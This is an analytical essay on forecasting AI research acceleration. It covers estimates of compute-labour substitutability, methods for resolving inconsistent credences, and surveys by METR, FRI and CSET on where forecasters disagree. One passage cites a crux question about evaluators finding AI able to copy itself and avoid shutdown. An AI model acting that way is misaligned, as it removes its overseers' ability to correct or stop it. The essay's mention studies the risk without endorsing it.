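The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research produced two estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at what AI companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if labour and compute can easily replace each other, companies should have used much more compute per researcher. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted their equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

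They then replaced the compute input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, so the natural reading is zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while an experiment of frontier size became more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages rise by 10%, the price of compute halves and the largest training run grows fourfold. Relative to a unit of compute, a researcher then costs 2.2 times as much as before. But an experiment of frontier size costs twice as much, so relative to the experiment, a researcher costs only 0.55 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their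 money on compute. If the input is compute, this is what you would expect if it and researchers are substitutes, since compute had become relatively cheaper. If the input is experiments, companies spent a growing share on them even as they became relatively more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't easily replace them.

The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second model, never changes in their data. They say the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs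 in 2024. The two figures may define training differently, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, and in their theory the conditions for unlimited acceleration are very different above and below 1. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate without limit whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, unlimited acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

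A tenfold speedup requires much less than unlimited acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.89, multiplying labour by a thousand still speeds up progress about 16-fold. So a forecaster could accept that estimate, reject an unlimited explosion, and still expect TENFOLD.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Whitfill and Wu's two models differ in whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they probably don't. Over the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If those experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't.

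Forethought also doubts that elasticities from the rest of the economy apply to AI. Estimates from other fields imply that progress could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast with unlimited labour. But these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, not a thousand, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

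The note's author settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would make progress less than ten times as fast. In effect, he uses a belief close to TENFOLD to lower his credence in EXPERIMENTS. This is a legitimate way to resolve the contradiction, and he supports it with specific ways to save compute, such as stopping failed experiments early. But a sceptic who is confident in EXPERIMENTS can reason in the opposite direction, and he accepts that this reply is worth exploring. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

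The argument from the past decade assumes that algorithmic progress is separate from the growth of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. At this scale, all the changes they tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

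They trace most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they compared the two designs at higher levels of performance. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they get a 352-fold gain from transformers and another 3.7-fold gain from the better balance. Counted in doublings, these two gains make up 88% of the total they can account for.

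The study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and the study leaves out everything after 2023. But if its results are even roughly right, a forecaster can't assume that the historical rate of algorithmic progress would continue with fixed compute. In one example from the study, developers train ever larger models with the same algorithm, and efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

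Scale-dependent gains are also harder to discover, because an idea that works very well at scale may look mediocre in a small test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) finds that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. This supports only a weaker version of EXPERIMENTS, because researchers might need just an occasional large experiment to confirm the results of thousands of small ones.

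(Gundlach and colleagues also found that the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of ways to save compute, which they multiplied to get 5.8, could suffer from the same problem.)

Work from 2026 leaves the question open. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the regular relationships between compute and performance hold even for very small models, but only with careful tuning. It says small experiments are usable today for research on model design, but much less so for research on data. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) points out that most public demonstrations of autonomous AI research use models of about 124 million parameters, where an agent can retry after a failure with little compute. With a 30-billion-parameter model, a single trial can take weeks, and retrying takes too much compute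 to be practical.

On the other side, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that giving research agents much more powerful chips did not improve their papers. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The limit was the agents' ability to design experiments. This result covers only today's agents on small projects, and compute could become the bottleneck once agents can use it well.

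*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to measuring substitution. It tests how much an AI can get out of a given amount of compute through its choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5 got more out of it when it reasoned for longer, and at the highest setting it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment before running it. More reasoning can apparently replace some experimental compute. But reasoning also uses chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to take them from other work.

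None of this gives a value for σ. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate, including their own estimates of r, rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues, who call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

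Asking how much faster progress would be with twice the labour reveals little about the elasticity of substitution. Under the CES formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast at an elasticity of 2, a difference no manager could detect. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8 and 4.3, so an experiment that uses AI agents to multiply a team's labour tenfold would be much more informative.

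### A conflict that is only apparent

Some contradictions disappear once the terms are clear. One forecaster might say AI progress will accelerate sharply, while another says it will slow down. Both can be right if the first means algorithmic efficiency and the second means the broad capabilities that matter to the economy.

Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to A^0.2, where A is the level of efficiency, so the feedback loop sustains itself. Suppose also that the effect of each further 1% gain in efficiency on broad capabilities falls in proportion to A^(−0.3). Broad capabilities then grow at a rate proportional to A^(−0.1). After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing half as fast.

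In the general condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, broad capabilities accelerate only if the feedback in algorithms outweighs any decline in how much algorithmic improvements help other fields. They think such a decline is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while progress in other fields may be held up by a lack of data. Gains in algorithms could also spill over into these fields later.

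The reconciliation fails if AI research depends on the scarce data. The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research group GovAI, who thinks it does. He thinks designing experiments and coordinating many parallel projects are skills that take real-world experience to learn. If he is right, a shortage of data would slow progress on algorithms too, and the two forecasters would disagree after all. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects money to solve the data shortage.

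### Repairing an inconsistent set

Before changing any credences, a forecaster should check that the claims use terms in the same way. For LABOUR, EXPERIMENTS and TENFOLD, she needs to know whether "progress" means algorithms or capabilities, what baseline "ten times" refers to, and whether the claims cover the same years. If LABOUR is about 2029 and TENFOLD allows until 2035, compute could grow a lot in between.

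Next she should drop claims one at a time to find the smallest set that still conflicts. LABOUR contains two statements, that AI multiplies research labour and that compute stays roughly fixed. The conflict remains if she drops the statement about labour but disappears if she drops the one about compute, so the smallest inconsistent set is fixed compute, EXPERIMENTS and TENFOLD. Better evidence about how many AI researchers a company could run would therefore not resolve the conflict.

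Then she can lower her credence in the claim with the weakest independent evidence. That will often be TENFOLD, because many people believe it mainly as a consequence of other claims. If the problem is EXPERIMENTS, where the evidence supports two rival models, it is better to weight each model and calculate the probability of TENFOLD under each.

A forecaster can also resolve the conflict formally by moving to the nearest coherent credences, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared changes. Joel Predd and colleagues used this method in 2008 to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip some questions. The forecaster with credences of 80%, 70% and 80% is 30 points over the limit, so she takes ten points off each to get 70%, 60% and 70%.

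The new credences have a lower total squared error than the old ones, whichever claims turn out true. For example, the total falls from 0.57 to 0.54 if LABOUR and TENFOLD are true and EXPERIMENTS is false, and from 1.77 to 1.34 if all three are false.

That guarantee is modest, because the method doesn't account for the evidence behind each credence. It lowers a credence based on years of data as much as it lowers a guess. The forecaster can correct for this by giving more weight to changes to a well-supported claim. If changes to LABOUR count double, the result is 74%, 58% and 68%. But a claim can also get extra weight by accident. If her list includes TENFOLD twice in different words, TENFOLD falls by only six points and the other two claims fall by twelve each.

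A more serious problem is that the method stops as soon as the credences are barely coherent. Credences of 70%, 60% and 70% add up to exactly 2, which is the expected number of true claims. Since no more than two of the claims can be true, the forecaster would have to be certain that exactly two are. She would then have to be sure of a tenfold speedup (TENFOLD) if AI failed to multiply research labour (LABOUR is false), which is absurd.

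She can avoid this by going through the possible combinations herself. Suppose she keeps her probabilities of 70% for LABOUR and 60% for EXPERIMENTS, and treats them as independent. TENFOLD is impossible if both are true. She gives it a 60% chance if LABOUR is true and EXPERIMENTS is false, and a 10% chance if LABOUR is false. Its probability is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 20%, compared with the 70% she got from the formal method.

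## Where informed forecasters part ways

A forecaster with coherent credences can still disagree sharply with someone who has read the same evidence. Several studies have looked for the source of such disagreements by asking people with opposing forecasts what would change their minds. The participants agreed more about how fast AI research might go than about how faster research would affect the world.

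### A pilot on threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. The speed would count as tripled if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

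To reach this target, algorithmic progress would have to be nearly six times as fast as it is now if training compute kept growing at its recent pace. At the recent rate, effective compute doubles about 3.8 times a year, with 2.2 doublings from more training compute and 1.6 from better algorithms. Tripling the total would therefore take 9.2 doublings a year from algorithms. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require an uplift of about 24, compared with the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. The two years must also begin by January 2027. Otherwise, if progress stayed at the old pace throughout 2027, the following year would have to bring five years' worth of progress at that pace.

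The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached various levels of research ability. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Assuming that AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, barely changed either group's forecasts, because many participants expected that by 2027 anyway. One participant thought companies would train for the benchmark, perhaps unintentionally, without their models gaining broader skills.

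The forecasters disagreed more when they assumed instead that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Those superforecasters evidently doubted that automation would speed up progress that much, or that it would do so before 2029.

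The groups were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, covering world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained. For example, if both forecasts doubled, 18% and 0.5% would become 36% and 1%.

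The participants' written reasons show that they had imagined different scenarios. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

Invented numbers can show which of these differences matters more. Suppose both forecasters ignore extreme events without AGI. An expert is 90% sure that the acceleration means AGI and gives an extreme event a 40% chance if AGI exists, so his overall forecast is 36%. A superforecaster gives 50% and 1%, so hers is 0.5%. Adopting the expert's reading of the condition would raise her forecast only to 0.9%, while adopting his view of AGI's effects would raise it to 20%. Clearer wording would therefore have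 removed little of the gap, unless the two groups also meant different things by AGI.

All these figures come from just eight experts. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can move it. Only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or experience in machine learning research, and METR says the group does not represent AI experts in general. On several questions, their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

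### What makes a question a crux

METR concludes that finding out whether AI can match people on month-long research projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. To check this claim, we need to know what both groups would think if it turned out that AI can't.

A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably reduce a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose an optimist gives a tenfold speedup a 40% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. They consider whether AI will beat human researchers at month-long projects by the end of 2027:

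| | Chance of yes | Speedup if yes | Speedup if no | Speedup overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster's expected shift is the average size of her change of mind, ignoring its direction. If she gives the speedup a probability p now, and gives "yes" a probability q, it is

q × |p(if yes) − p| + (1 − q) × |p(if no) − p|

The optimist's expected shift, regardless of direction, is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 points, and the sceptic's is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. If upward and downward shifts cancelled out, both figures would be zero, because a coherent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her forecast on average.

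The optimist and the sceptic are now 30 points apart. The gap would shrink to 20 points if the answer to the question were yes, and to 5 if it were no. The optimist, who thinks yes is likely, expects an average gap of about 16 points, while the sceptic expects 8. The question is a good crux because both expect the answer to bring their forecasts closer together.

The question narrows the gap on average because the two forecasters disagree about its answer. If both had given "yes" the same probability, the answer could not have reduced the gap on average, however much it changed their forecasts. Suppose both say 50%. The optimist would move to 65% after a yes and 15% after a no, while the sceptic would move to 15% after a yes and 5% after a no. The optimist's expected shift is now 25 points, but the gap would be 50 points after a yes and 10 after a no, which still averages 30.

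The same arithmetic applies to METR's pilot. If both groups gave AI a 30% chance of beating people at month-long projects, their forecasts of acceleration would be 2.5 points apart after a success and 16 points apart after a failure, with the superforecasters falling to about 4% and the experts staying near 20%. It would be strange for one person to be equally confident of acceleration whether or not AI could do the research, but these are medians, and individual experts may have moved in opposite directions. They may also have been almost certain that AI would pass, or thought that passing in 2027 would come too late to matter by 2029. The pilot is therefore a good reason to watch month-long projects, but only a success would clearly bring the two groups' forecasts together.

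### Eight weeks of argument

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), also searched for cruxes. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, so neither side was a random sample of informed opinion.

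Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued and made forecasts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Arguments made during the study don't explain all of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had gained the attention of policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

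Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The Institute then asked whether the two sides expected different things to happen soon. Participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030, and the Institute scored them in two ways. Value of information measures how much one forecaster should expect to learn from a question's answer, and value of discrimination measures how much the answer should be expected to narrow the disagreement between two forecasters.

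One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%.

Participants could still expect to learn something from individual questions. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In one of the Institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%, an expected shift of 7.5 points. In the other, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers a question with the same chance of a yes. A yes would raise his forecast to 3.37% and a no would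 lower it to 0.41%, an expected shift of about one point. On average, the questions would reduce entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, by about 5% for her and 9% for him.

The questions that mattered most to each group were usually different. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. News that reassured or alarmed one side might therefore not change the other's view. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but learning more about these would have done little to change either group's view.

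The Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single strong crux, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That may be true of these groups, but it isn't true in general. The optimist and the sceptic above have a strong crux and are still 30 points apart, because they disagree even more about its answer.

Longer-term expectations explained more. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. People who expected AI research to accelerate sharply once AI matched human researchers would be unlikely to put centuries between those events. So the sceptics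 probably doubted either that progress would speed up that much or that more capable AI would gain that much power. The Institute says it has yet to explain this long delay.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to doubt. One very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

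### Four pictures of automated research

The CSET workshop of July 2025 found a similar problem for AI research itself. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of how automation might proceed:

| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | Becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster |
| Fizzle | A growing share of research | Levels off early, because each advance does too little to produce the next |
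| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of work | Speeds up until the remaining human work limits it |
| Expanding pie | Today's tasks, while new ones keep appearing for people | May be very fast, with people still central |

The explosion picture assumes that faster progress soon overcomes any bottleneck in research. In the fizzle picture, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the returns to research are weaker. The Amdahl's law picture assumes that the tasks AI can do now differ in kind from the rest, perhaps because they are easy to describe and check.

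Each side can explain away evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. If AI took over more research tasks, forecasters who expected fast progress would expect the trend to continue. Those who expected slow progress would think AI was using up the easy tasks and nearing a point where progress would stall.

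A result can't separate two views if both made it equally likely. If the optimist and the sceptic each gave a 90% chance to AI writing most of an AI company's code by 2026, neither should change their mind about an explosion when AI reaches that milestone. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which AI agents did all the engineering but showed poor research judgement, doesn't separate the views either, because believers in an explosion can expect judgement to come next, while believers in Amdahl's law can say that judgement is the task that will remain.

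Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the matter, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. That seems right for any one indicator, but the four pictures have different implications for pairs of indicators. In both an explosion and a fizzle, AI does a rising share of the research, but in a fizzle algorithmic progress doesn't speed up as that share rises. Under Amdahl's law, the work left to people in 2028 is work they were already doing in 2026, whereas on the expanding-pie view much of it is new. An AI company could check for both differences by recording what its researchers do each year and how much compute its latest methods save.

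One such indicator from the workshop's list is the share of experimental compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI, which would show how far a company trusts AI's judgement. Another is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. Hiring could be a late signal, because a company might sideline its human researchers before it changes its staffing.

Toner and colleagues also sort benchmarks of AI research into four levels, from engineering up through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Progress at the top level may not be visible until shortly before full automation, so they suggest tracking how long AI takes to get through each lower level. This could help predict when full automation will happen, but only if the upper levels are not a different kind of problem,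 and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

The workshop discussion also helps explain why METR's two groups differed so much over extreme events. An AI that automates AI research will affect other fields quickly if it can learn them from little data and without much real-world trial and error. If it needs a lot of data, or must run slow experiments one after another, large effects outside AI companies will come later than automation inside them. Tests of how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task could therefore be a better crux for this question than any measure of research speed.

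### Inputs and trust in the model

Forecasters can also agree on a model's inputs but reject its output. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar and the Institute later put some of the forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses the relationship between compute and performance to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, then projects when it will arrive.

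The tournament supplied three inputs: how much the largest training run costs, how fast that spending grows, and how fast algorithms improve. Spending growth affected the result most.

| | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
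| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs lowered the model's probability for 2070 by 23 points, and their own answer was another 49 points lower. For the experts, the corresponding drops were 11 and 49 points. So most of the gap between Epoch's default result and the forecasters' own views does not come from the inputs they were asked about.

We can estimate how little they trusted the model. Suppose a superforecaster thought the model had some chance w of giving the right probability, and that transformative AI was otherwise impossible by 2070. Then w would be 3.75/53, or about 7%. For the experts, it would be about 25%. Both figures would be lower if they thought transformative AI was possible even when the model was wrong.

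Some of that distrust may come from a difference in definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than in any earlier year, while the model is about the compute needed to train a system. A forecaster might think such a system could exist for decades without the economy growing that fast. The comparison also keeps Epoch's values for every other input, and the forecasters might have rejected those values. Epoch's staff did not treat the model's output as their overall view either. Lifland, similarly, adds time to the dates his own model produces.

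The forecasters' inputs now look too low. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress came from a question about image classifiers. The superforecasters' answers imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, and the experts' answers imply 1.4 to 1.7. Estimates for language models now start at about 3. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year, which would be very hard to achieve if spending grew by only 11%. The forecasters submitted their final answers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. But someone who now accepts higher inputs can still reject the model's date, because the larger disagreement was about the model.

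### Tracing a disagreement to its source

These studies found four kinds of disagreement, and each has its own test:

- Meanings: The forecasters have different events in mind. They can replace the disputed word with a description, such as what the AI can do and at what cost, and see whether their numbers change.
- Conditionals: They disagree about how likely one event makes another. Each can say what she would believe after a yes and after a no.
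- Priors about consequences: They agree on what AI can do but start with different beliefs about how easily the world changes. They can describe one AI system in detail and each forecast only its effects.
- Trust in models: They disagree about how far to believe a calculation. They can run both sets of inputs through the same model and compare each result with its owner's actual forecast.

The order matters, because a difference in meaning can look like any of the others. METR's superforecasters may have seemed sceptical about the effects of AGI partly because some of them weren't imagining AGI. Once the two forecasters agree on the meaning, they can exchange one number at a time, as in the example of the expert and the superforecaster. If exchanging a number hardly changes either total, they can stop arguing about that number, even if they strongly disagree about it.

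Better data would help most with conditionals, since AI companies could measure how progress changes as AI does more of the research. It would help less with priors about consequences, because no one has seen what follows a threefold acceleration of AI. Forecasters have to rely on comparisons with electricity, pandemics or the arrival of humans, and their answers depend largely on which comparison they choose.

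### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to differences between people. So if the experts agreed on their central estimates but stayed as unsure as they are now, about half of the variation would remain.

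The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

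These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so someone who held the median expert's views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) rather than 50%, and would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates for an automated coder, 2028 and 2030, are far earlier, but automating coding at one company is a much lower bar than outperforming professionals in every office job.

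Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on the narrower question of when METR's time horizon for 80% success would reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. In early May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

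Experts and superforecasters both now expect AI to matter more than they did in mid-2025, and the superforecasters have moved further. The panel rates AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

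*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the next survey, held in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. METR's pilot had found superforecasters far less worried than experts, but METR had asked a different, much smaller group about much larger events over a shorter period. The new result does at least show that superforecasters aren't sceptical about every kind of harm from AI.

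The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The survey described the rapid scenario as one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so panelists did not have to work out what a given growth rate would mean. The fivefold difference doesn't measure how much risk speed adds, because a conditional forecast differs from a causal one, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. For instance, rapid progress may be more likely where governments regulate AI lightly, and light regulation could itself raise the risk.

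An earlier survey asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of events, and the Institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of panelists to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its wording but said the main findings still held.

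Forecasters can give similar answers to a clearly worded question for very different reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions in late 2025, including 92 and 86 gigawatts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030. But in their written reasons, some panelists saw the building boom as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify it. Two panelists could both predict 90 gigawatts, but if AI companies' revenue kept growing several-fold a year, the one who had feared a bubble would have much more reason to raise her forecast.
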